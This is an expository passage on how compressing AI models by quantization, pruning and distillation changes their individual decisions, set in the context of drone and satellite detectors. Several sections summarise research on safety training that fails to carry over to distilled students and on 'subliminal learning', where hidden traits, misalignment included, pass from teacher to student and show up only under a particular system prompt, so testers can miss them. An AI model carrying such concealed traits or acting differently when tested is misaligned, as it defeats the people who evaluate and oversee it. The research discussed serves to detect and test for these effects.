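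The 13-billion-weight version shows how gains and losses can cancel out. Quantizing it with AWQ changed 6.0% of its right answers and 14.6% of its wrong ones. Suppose it had answered 550 of 1,000 questions correctly. It would lose 33 of those, and about 66 of its 450 wrong answers would change. If half of those 66 became right, it would gain 33, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Half is more than the one in three expected from chance, but Dutta and colleagues note that the remaining options are not equally likely.

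Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, give a formula for the effect of the margin. They studied *reward models*, which score the answers of other models so that software can pick the better one. They treat quantization as random noise of typical size $\sigma$ added to the margin $m$:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula gives a flip rate of 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of $\sigma$ and about 2% for a margin of $2\sigma$. In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. The formula overestimated the total number of flips every time, typically by 20 to 45%. It did worse for chat models acting as judges, and for one of them it predicted a flip rate of 23.6% when the actual rate was 37.6%.

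Quantization can change about half of a model's choices when its top options are nearly tied. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports on two language models that fill in several words at once. When the margin between the top two options was below 0.1, quantization to 4 bits changed 47% of one model's choices and 51% of the other's.

Small models have more near ties relative to their quantization noise. When Shewale and colleagues applied one 4-bit method to their smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights, 24.9% of its decisions had margins below $2\sigma$ and 6.8% flipped. For a model of the same family with 8 billion weights, 7.0% had margins below $2\sigma$ and 1.2% flipped. This is discouraging for small drones, which have to carry small models, but nobody has shown that detectors follow the same pattern.

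The balance between gains and losses is not guaranteed. In a near tie, the model's first choice is hardly better than its second, so flips go both ways. Heavier noise also reaches answers with wide margins, most of which are right, so losses should pull ahead. The results that Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) report in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* mostly fit this. They quantized two *decision models*, which pick one option from a fixed list, and asked each version 31,275 questions:

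| Model and format | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9 billion weights, 8-bit (FP8) | 193 | 129 | 52 | −64 |
| 9 billion weights, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
| 9 billion weights, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 |
| 27 billion weights, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |

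Accuracy alone is most misleading in the last row. The larger model gave six fewer right answers out of 31,275, but it got wrong 436 questions that it had previously got right. Even the worst version in the table lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Bit width alone doesn't determine whether the flips cancel. In Shewale and colleagues' tests, one reward model lost 60 right decisions and gained 59 when quantized to NF4, a 4-bit format. With GPTQ, also at 4 bits, it lost 200 and gained 74.

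### Scores that move while the answer stays the same

Compression can also change the scores behind an answer without changing the answer itself. *KL divergence* measures how far the compressed model's probabilities have moved from the full model's. If the full model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the compressed model gives it $q_i$, then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

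It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Two invented yes-or-no questions show how it differs from counting changed answers:

| Question | Full model, yes / no | Compressed model, yes / no | KL divergence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a truck? | 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% | 0.23 | Unchanged |
| Is there a bridge? | 51% / 49% | 49% / 51% | 0.0008 | Changed |

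The model's confidence shifts far more on the first question, but only the second answer changes. If a drone acts on detections above 80% confidence, the first shift is the one that matters, because the compressed model's confidence in "truck" no longer passes the threshold. Engineers can also compute KL divergence on unlabeled footage.

Over a whole test set, KL divergence and flips usually rise together. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between them (1 would mean that both rank the compressed models in the same order). Converting one into the other is harder. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 language models with the originals and counted every change in the most likely next token. A small disturbance changes the margin in proportion to its size but changes KL divergence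 in proportion to the square of its size, so cutting KL divergence to a quarter only halves the number of changed tokens. The conversion factor also varied fourfold between models and kinds of text.

To compare figures from different reports, Felicio recommends *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0.30 for the truck question and 0.02 for the bridge. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, without any fitting. KL divergence works well for ranking several compressed versions of one model on the same text.

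In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden shifts in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights. They asked it 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photo. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits changed 265 answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, or three questions. That works out to 134 right answers becoming wrong and 131 wrong answers becoming right.

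They then tested whether compression moved the yes and no scores in the same direction as hiding the photo would. To hide it, they replaced the model's internal image data with one fixed average and recorded how far the gap between the two scores moved. On their scale, 0 means compression caused no movement in that direction, and 1 means it moved the gap as far as hiding the photo did. The average was 0.009 at 8 bits and 0.076 at 4 bits. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, showed the same pattern much more weakly, with 0.0002 at 8 bits and 0.014 at 4 bits.

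The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that a 4-bit model relies less on the picture. LLaVA's changed answers matched its answers without the photo no more often than chance would predict, and removing the photo affected the 4-bit version about as much as the original. The result also depended on how the team hid the photo. With a plain gray image, the average shift was close to zero or slightly negative. Saha and colleagues add that their score covers only questions with two possible answers, that its average has no confidence intervals, and that their results do not establish that the model is safe to deploy. They did the arithmetic at 16 bits rather than on low-precision hardware. The study does show that the scores can change while nearly all the answers stay the same.

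### Inputs unlike the test data

Quantization changes a model's answers more often when the inputs are less familiar. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) quantized eight networks to 8 and 16 bits with Google's and Apple's conversion tools. They tested the networks on ordinary data and on 42 sets that differed from the training data, such as blurred pictures or photos from new cameras, and counted every label that changed. In 241 of 294 comparisons, more labels changed on the unfamiliar data. This count is rough because some of the unfamiliar sets are larger than the ordinary ones, so more of their labels could change.

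The biggest increase in changed labels was in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Quantizing it to 8 bits changed 14 of 10,000 labels on ordinary images and 542 of 10,000 on images with artificial fog. Its accuracy in the fog rose by 0.78 points, so checking accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement. In another test, 8-bit quantization changed 326 of 8,154 labels, or 4%, in a network that identifies animals in wildlife-camera photos, but accuracy stayed the same.

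Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured both the margins and the changed answers. Their model, Laya, has 421 million weights and picks one of several options after reading a text. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on material like its training data and 21.4% on 800 public exam-style questions. At the typical margin, Laya rated its first choice about 300 times as likely as its second on the familiar material, but only about twice as likely on the exam questions.

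Of the 171 changed answers on the exam questions, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and 71 went from one wrong answer to another. So accuracy fell by only half a point, even though a fifth of the answers changed. This is an extreme case, since the full model got only 37% of these questions right. The familiar material was also synthetic and labeled by language models, and the results come from a few models of one type.

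Neither study used military images. In war, a detector that passed its tests on intact vehicles in clear weather may encounter smoke, mud, camouflage netting and burnt-out wrecks. If these conditions narrow its margins, as seems likely, the flip rate will be higher in the field than on the test range. Smoke would also make the full model less accurate, and that loss could be larger than any that compression adds. Khan and Tiwari suggest a simple check: run the full model on a sample of real inputs and count the near ties. A drone team could do this with unlabeled combat footage.

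### How many answers change when nothing is compressed?

Some answers change for reasons other than compression. When Shin ran the same 8-bit file on a Jetson's two processors, some of the answers differed. To work out how many changes compression caused, researchers need a *noise floor*, the number of answers that change when they rerun a model with the same weights.

Khan and Tiwari reran Laya at full precision with different batch sizes and with the questions in a different order. None of its 2,294 decisions changed. They call this a lower bound on how much decisions vary between runs, because all the runs used the same graphics card and software.

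Blagojevich and Sunderland varied more of the system. They put 2,400 questions to each of their two decision models and counted every changed answer:

| What they changed | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted the program, uncompressed model | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| Restarted the program, 4-bit model (NVFP4) | 20 | 4 to 22 |
| Ran the uncompressed model in another program | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
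| Raised the batch size from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Switched one arithmetic routine | 10 | 14 |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Every 4-bit version was clearly above the floor. The mildest 8-bit version was only just above the noisiest restart, although the program that ran it gave identical results after a restart. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore advise measuring the floor separately for each compressed version, and more than once. They treat changes after a restart as a fault to fix, and changes from quantization as a trade-off for saving memory.

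Testers cannot just subtract the floor from the total, because the effects of quantization and of the new program can partly cancel. This happened with one 8-bit version of the smaller model, which changed 51 answers compared with the uncompressed model in the same program, but only 47 compared with the uncompressed model in a different program.

These figures come from a desktop machine running server software. The noise floor on a drone could be higher or lower, and a team would have to measure it by running the same recorded frames through the deployed model several times.

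### Are flips harmless if accuracy holds?

A model that is right 80% of the time is equally useful whichever 80% it gets right if every error is equally serious, the real inputs resemble the test data, and nobody relies on the model being right in particular cases. A company that sorts millions of holiday photos, for example, can probably ignore flips. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely matches the benchmark.

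A flip at one step can also leave the final result unchanged. Shewale and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each of 1,000 maths problems. Depending on the model and method, quantization changed the pick for 15 to 66% of the problems but the final answer for only 3 to 10%, because many of the 64 answers reached the same result. Similarly, if a drone sees a vehicle in a hundred frames and uses the most common label, a flip in one frame could leave that label unchanged. But successive frames look alike, so a near tie between labels in one frame is likely to recur in the next, and both frames could flip.

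The objection is weaker when the benchmark and the real task differ. The 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B stayed within about a point of the original on MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. Its score in open conversation, which GPT-4 graded on a ten-point scale, fell from 7.43 to 7.02. Dutta and colleagues read the model's answers and found that it often ignored instructions, such as to begin a story with a given sentence. However, the smaller models showed no consistent decline, and GPT-4's grades are noisy.

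Accuracy also treats all errors as equal. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the first table are 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, and the 40 gains are all military and the 40 losses all civilian:

| | Full model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles missed | 100 | 60 |
| Civilian vehicles labeled military | 100 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The compressed model is as accurate as the original but puts 40% more civilian vehicles at risk. The 8% flip rate wouldn't reveal this either, so testers have to count each kind of error separately. A flip rate measures how much has changed, but not the effect of the changes. Felicio compared two pruned copies of one model. Pruning had changed almost the same share of tokens in each, but one copy had lost 33.3 points of accuracy on school maths problems and the other had gained 4.8.

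An enemy can also create close calls on purpose. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong but persuasive ones. A simple 4-bit rounding method made every model below 8 billion weights easier to fool, with 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones in total. The 8-billion-weight model showed no clear effect, and the effect reversed in a second family of models with NF4. Decoys and camouflage are meant to exploit a detector's mistakes similarly, but these studies did not test whether quantization makes them more effective.

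Flips also matter to people who have learned where a model goes wrong. Suppose crews have trained with the full model and know its 200 errors. Perhaps it mistakes snow-covered boulders for vehicles, so they check those cases themselves. With the compressed model, they would still catch 160 errors but would not expect the 40 new ones. Uncaught errors would rise from 0 to 40, although accuracy would still be 80%. Real crews would never catch all 200, but the new errors would still occur in cases where they had learned to trust the model. Similarly, if commanders ban the use of a detector over snow because the full model failed there, the ban may not cover the conditions where the compressed model fails.

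Asking a person to check uncertain answers would catch many flips, but not all. Across six compressed versions of Laya, an average of 23.4% of decisions changed among the fifth of decisions where the full model was least confident, compared with 2.6% among the fifth where it was most confident. But in tests on small color pictures, Hu and colleagues found 226 changed labels where the model's first choice had led by more than 95 percentage points. All of them came from Google's 8-bit converter. A drone that has lost its link also can't ask a person to check its answers.

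## Is a pruned or distilled model still the model that was tested?

A quantized model still has all the weights of the tested one, each shifted slightly. A pruned model is missing some of those weights, and retraining has often changed the rest. A distilled student is a different network, which may not share any weights with its teacher. A team that tested only the full model therefore has less evidence about how a pruned or distilled version will behave than about how a quantized one will.

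### How pruning chooses what to delete

The simplest rule, *magnitude pruning*, deletes the weights closest to zero. Unlike the quantization method AWQ, it ignores how large the inputs to those weights are. In large language models, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda that takes this into account. It runs sample text through the model and gives the weight between input $j$ and output $i$ the score

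$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures how large input $j$ was across the sample. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring weights for each output.

Suppose an engineer wants to delete two of the four weights from the rounding example, and the first input is 10 while the others are 1:

| Weight | Input | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
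| 0.12 | 10 | 0.12 (deleted) | 1.20 |
| −0.53 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 (deleted) |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 (deleted) | 0.07 (deleted) |
| 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The original layer outputs 1.65. After magnitude pruning it outputs 0.38, and after pruning with Wanda it outputs 2.11. Wanda's error is about a third of magnitude pruning's, but rounding the same weights to 4 bits would have given 1.82, which is closer to the original than either.

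When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from a 7-billion-weight Llama model, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda, another pruning method. The 65-billion-weight version lost only 0.3 percentage points with Wanda. Pruning, like quantization, reduces accuracy more in small models.

Deleting scattered weights leaves a matrix of the same size with zeros in it, which saves little memory or time on ordinary hardware. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama with half its weights zeroed this way. On a data-centre chip, the pruned model used as much memory as the original and ran only 2% faster. Zeroing two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some NVIDIA chips can exploit, made the model 72% faster but still saved no memory in that test.

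Engineers delete whole channels or layers to make the file itself smaller. This damages the model so much that they usually retrain it, adjusting the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Many language-model developers now retrain by distillation, which teaches the pruned model to imitate the original. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish-language model made this way. After retraining, even the weights that survived pruning differ from those in the tested model.

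### Which answers pruning costs

Pruning, like quantization, can flip answers without moving accuracy much. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, asked which answers change. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and trained 30 copies of a classifier at each level of pruning, because two single models could differ by luck. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy moved significantly more or less than the model's overall accuracy. They counted an image as changed if the most common answer among the 30 compressed copies differed from the most common answer among the 30 full ones:

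| Version | Accuracy | Affected classes, of 1,000 | Changed images, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 8-bit, weights and activations | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

The statistical test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so about 50 classes would look affected by chance. That makes the 68 classes at 30% pruning weak evidence, but chance cannot explain 637. Among the affected classes, the average loss was also much larger than the average gain, and the small change in overall accuracy was concentrated in a few classes.

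The changed images were hard even for the full model, which got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged that 44% of the changed ones required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others, so some of the apparent damage is only disagreement with a bad label.

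Poor image quality widened the gap. The 90%-pruned model's accuracy was 40% lower than the full model's on photos with artificial shot noise, which resembles the grain in low-light photos, and 8% lower on photos with altered brightness.

The training data for a drone's detector might include very few ambulances. If a test set of 1,000 vehicles includes ten ambulances, and pruning cuts the number that the model recognizes from eight to four, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

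Newer work on images supports the concern about rare classes. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that classify chest X-rays and photos of skin lesions. The most common X-ray class had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With all four pruning methods they tried, performance on rarer conditions generally declined sooner and by more. They suggest this happens because a network learns several overlapping ways to recognize a common condition but may depend on a handful of weights for a rare one, though they did not test this directly.

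Whether compression changes a text classifier's answer seems to depend more on how difficult the text is than on how rare its class is. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) applied Hooker's method to text classifiers and found changed answers in both rare and common classes. The texts with changed answers tended to be longer and more complex.

The evidence conflicts on which facts chat models lose when they are compressed. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. After compression, the models usually lost a larger share of the well-known facts they had previously answered correctly than of the obscure ones. For example, after 5% of its layers were removed, one model got 19% of these obscure facts wrong and 38 to 40% of the more popular ones. The pattern was less consistent on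 a second set of questions. In contrast, *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that pruning damaged detailed knowledge about particular people and characters more than general knowledge.

Some of the damage to individual classes comes from careless pruning and is avoidable. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, studied a network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. The network has about 30,000 parameters, which makes it close in size to the Tartu drone detector. Biswas removed 80% of the weights from every layer, then retrained the rest. Accuracy fell by 16 points, but the average F1 score across classes, which combines misses and false alarms, halved from 0.542 to 0.271, and 17 classes were badly damaged.

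The first layer had only 192 weights, and pruning left it with 38. Nearly half of its 64 filters had lost every connection to the input. Leaving all 192 weights unpruned reduced the drop in average score from 0.271 to 0.013. Biswas also repaired most of the damage without changing any weights, by recomputing the averages that the network uses to rescale its activations. These findings are compatible with Hooker's results, which came from much larger networks whose first layer is usually left unpruned. They suggest that builders of tiny detectors should check the pruning recipe before accepting the loss of a class in exchange for a smaller model.

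### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the teacher and the student process the same inputs, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

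$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = -\tau^2 \sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}} \log p_j^{\text{student}} \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers on labeled data and the second penalizes differences from the teacher, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. The $z_j$ are a network's raw scores for each class. The *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how much attention the student pays to the teacher's less likely answers. If the teacher gives an image scores of 6 for "truck", 4 for "bus" and 0 for "tree", the student's targets are:

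| Temperature | Truck | Bus | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

At a temperature of 1, the student learns little more than that this is a truck. At 4, it also learns that the teacher treats trucks as much more similar to buses than to trees. The student can also inherit the teacher's weaknesses. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) compared image classifiers with their students and found that accuracy differed significantly in 10 to 41% of classes, depending on the dataset and temperature. Students distilled at higher temperatures kept more of the teacher's uneven performance across classes.

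For language models, developers often use a simpler method. The teacher generates answers to many prompts, and the student trains on that text as if people had written it.

The student is trained on the teacher's behavior only for the chosen inputs, so that choice matters. In one of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, a small network that reads handwritten digits matched its teacher on over 99% of test images after training on enough extra examples. On small color photos in 100 classes, extra computer-generated photos raised agreement, but it stayed below 80%. Adding random noise or pictures of house numbers made the student worse. A drone team that distills a detector using only summer footage gives the student no examples of how the teacher handles snow.

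### Good scores, different answers

A distilled model (the student) can be as accurate as the model it was trained to imitate (the teacher) and still give different answers. Stanton and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a student that had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle have copied the teacher exactly. The teacher classified 74.8% of the images correctly and the student 75.3%, but they gave the same answer on only 85.5% of the images.

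Even that figure overstates how much the student copied from its teacher, because two good classifiers agree on most easy images even if neither learned from the other. In the experiments on small photos, students trained to imitate an unrelated model often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as the teacher's own student did.

Training was the main obstacle to matching the teacher. A smaller student with its teacher's architecture agreed with it on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement approached 100% only when the student's starting weights were at least three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's finished weights. A student made by pruning its teacher might similarly benefit from starting with weights taken from the teacher.

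Later studies have not overturned this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that when training data is scarce, students that agree more closely with their teachers tend to gain more accuracy, but agreement never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how closely a student agrees with its teacher and how well the student performs. On two sets of maths problems, students that agreed more with their teachers did worse.

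A student can also keep one ability and lose another. von Rad and colleagues compared several compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was Minitron-Depth, which NVIDIA made by deleting half the layers and then distilling from the original model:

| Version | MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | School maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 61.4% | 76.8% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 61.2% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
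| Half the weights deleted (Wanda) | 40.6% | 19.5% | 20.7% |
| Half the layers deleted, then distilled | 60.9% | 30.0% | 14.0% |

Someone who tested the distilled model only on MMLU would conclude that it was almost as good as the original, even though it had lost more than half of its maths score and half of its instruction-following score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and according to *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pruned language models can often still pick the right answer from a list when they can no longer produce it themselves. A drone's language model would not have such a list when it has to write a report or plan.

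### Does safety training reach the student?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a distilled model may get no such training of its own. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights, received safety training that used 106,000 prompts labeled as safe or unsafe. DeepSeek made its small distilled versions by training existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on about 800,000 examples of R1's output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that no separate safety training is documented for these versions. R1's safety training could therefore affect them only through those examples.

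*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave toxic answers 20.3% of the time, against 17.7% for the chat models, and stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, against 4.9%. Their accuracy on moral questions was also lower, at 52.5% against 59.1%, but they did better on privacy. The paper did not compare the distilled models with their teachers, so its results cannot show how much of a teacher's safety training failed to transfer.

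von Rad and colleagues did compare students with the models they came from. Their safety score combines resistance to attempts to trick the model, refusal of harmful requests and avoidance of needless refusals. Two Minitron students kept 84% and 86% of the original's score. A student of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B kept 92% of its teacher's score on knowledge but only 72% on safety. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, including pruned and quantized versions, the rank correlation between retained ability and retained safety was −0.04, or essentially none. With so few combinations, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed, but clearly a good ability score is no substitute for a safety test.

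Distilling from a more capable teacher does not reliably make the student safer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested distillation as a way to teach safe reasoning and found a gap between teachers and students that did not depend in any simple way on the teacher's size or ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that safety examples from larger teachers did not consistently give small students a better balance of safety and reasoning.

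These results matter for the vision-language models and planners that builders hope to put on drones next, if the builders rely on limits trained into a larger model. Small object detectors have no refusal behavior to lose.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Nief, Fu and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the lists, and asked the student about its favorite animal.

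Qwen 2.5 7B named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training, and up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, note that misalignment, such as a tendency towards harmful behavior, can pass to a student model in the same way.

The effect is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights (a common shortcut called LoRA), but not when they trained all the weights. They also failed to produce it in Llama 3.1. Developers who distill a model to compress it often train all the student's weights, so they may face less risk than the headline result suggests.

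The most worrying result for testers is that one student's behavior depended on its *system prompt*, the standing instruction that a language model receives before the user's question. The student was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt but 0.9% of the time under one that called it Qwen, so a tester who used the second prompt would have found nothing wrong.

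The transfer of hidden traits from teacher to student also depends on how the two models are related and how much data the student trains on. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarizes a mathematical result from Cloud and colleagues that if student and teacher start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least no further away. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured strength of a hidden trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000.

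A student made by pruning a model and then distilling from the original is closely related to its teacher. This may help the student keep useful behavior, but it could also make hidden traits easier to pass on. Nobody seems to have tested this in a model built for a drone.

Egan and colleagues have a method that doesn't require testers to know which trait to look for. They train on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a weight change that all the training runs share. This recovered the animal preferences, and removing the shared change suppressed them with almost no effect on performance. A drone builder who downloads only a finished student could not easily do this, because the method needs the teacher's output and the student's original weights.

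### What a test of the teacher is worth

A teacher's accuracy gives a rough idea of how accurate a student might be on inputs like those used for distillation. It is a poor guide to which inputs the student will get wrong, especially on a drone, where a small student would usually have a different architecture from its teacher and less capacity to copy it.

The teacher's faults are more useful to a tester than its strengths. If the teacher confuses ambulances with military trucks, testers should check whether the student learned the same mistake. The student may not refuse a dangerous order even if the teacher does, and testers can only find out by testing the student.

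A lightly pruned model that nobody has retrained is closer to the original, so the full model's results predict its performance reasonably well on common, easy cases but poorly on rare classes and poor-quality images. Heavy pruning followed by retraining is closer to distillation, and the result needs testing as a new model.

This evidence comes from photo collections, medical images, internet traffic and chat models. There seems to be no public study of how pruning or distillation changes a military detector's behavior.

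## What do compressed detectors miss, and does their confidence still mean the same?

A detector reports an object only if its confidence score is above a threshold, so a small drop in scores can make the detector miss objects. A classifier depends less on how high its scores are because it always gives its top answer.

### From scores to detections

A detector's software removes duplicate boxes and discards every box that scores below the *operating threshold*. Testers compare the remaining boxes with boxes drawn by people, and usually count an object as found if the detector's box and the hand-drawn one overlap by at least 50%.

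*Recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its detections that are real objects. Suppose an image contains five vehicles. The detector proposes boxes for four of them, a rock and a shadow, and compression then lowers every score by a third:

| Box | Full model's score | Compressed model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Vehicle B | 0.81 | 0.54 |
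| Vehicle C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rock | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Vehicle D | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Shadow | 0.12 | 0.08 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the full model reports vehicles A, B and C, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would add the rock and vehicle D, making both figures 80%.

*Average precision* combines the results at all thresholds into one number. In its simplest form, testers lower the threshold step by step, note the precision each time another real object appears, and average these values, with a zero for any object that never appears:

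$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0}{5} = 0.76$$

*Mean average precision* averages this over the types of object, and often over several overlap requirements as well.

The compressed model ranks the boxes in the same order, so its average precision is also 0.76. But at a threshold of 0.50, it reports only vehicles A and B, so recall falls from 60% to 40%. A tester who compared only average precision would miss this drop. In this invented case, lowering the threshold to 0.33 restores the original detections exactly.

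### A quantized ship detector

A real detector showed much the same shift in October 2026. Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, wanted a satellite to find ships in its own pictures and send down only the useful parts. They trained YOLOX-S, a small detector, on satellite images of ports, canals and busy coasts, then quantized it to 8 bits and ran it on an embedded chip. The test images contained 1,596 vessels. Both versions used a threshold of 0.30, close to the value at which the full model best balanced misses against false alarms:

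| | Full model | 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vessels | 267 | 394 |
| False alarms | 236 | 198 |
| Recall | 83.8% | 76.1% |
| Precision | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Average precision, ignoring type | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Mean average precision, ten commonest types | 68.9% | 59.0% |
| Found vessels given the wrong type | 14.1% | 14.4% |

The number of missed ships rose by almost half. An operator who checked only the reported ships would have noticed nothing wrong, because a slightly larger share of them were real.

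The 8-bit version gave lower confidence scores to three quarters of the vessels that both versions found, which pushed some below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 cut the misses to about 17% of vessels, close to the full model's 16% at 0.30, but it also produced more false alarms. Goudemant and colleagues estimate that at 0.10 about a quarter of the detections in a whole satellite scene would be false.

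They describe the loss as largely a shift of the operating point, which seems right. But average precision also fell by 4.7 points, and a pure shift would have left it unchanged, as in the invented example. The 8-bit model can match the full model's recall or its precision, but it doesn't match both at either reported threshold.

The 9.9-point drop in mean average precision overstates the loss in recognizing types, because the share of found vessels with the wrong type hardly changed. The software removes duplicate boxes separately for each type, so if the network labels one vessel both "tanker" and "cargo ship", both boxes can remain. The 8-bit model produced these double labels more often, and each extra box counted as a false alarm. If an armed drone always acted on the more threatening label, it could attack a boat labeled both "fishing boat" and "patrol boat".

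### Why the old threshold marks a different trade-off

Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but makes a detector miss more objects. For the satellite, a false alarm wastes some transmission, while a missed ship may be lost for good, so Goudemant and colleagues used a low threshold of 0.10 when they estimated how much data to send.

In targeting, the harm from a miss or a false alarm depends on what the detector looks for. If it looks for tanks, a miss may let a tank through and a false alarm may put a tractor on the target list. If it looks for civilians near a target so that the drone can abort, a miss can get them killed, while a false alarm only wastes a sortie. Quantization that makes a detector report fewer objects would therefore make the tank detector somewhat safer for civilians but the civilian detector more dangerous to them.

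Suppose a commander approved a threshold of 0.30 because the full model missed 16% of targets and 15% of its detections were false. At the same threshold, the 8-bit ship detector would miss 24% of targets, and 14% of its detections would be false. Lowering the threshold would recover the missed targets but put more bystanders at risk. Someone with the authority to accept that risk should make the choice, rather than an engineer tuning the software.

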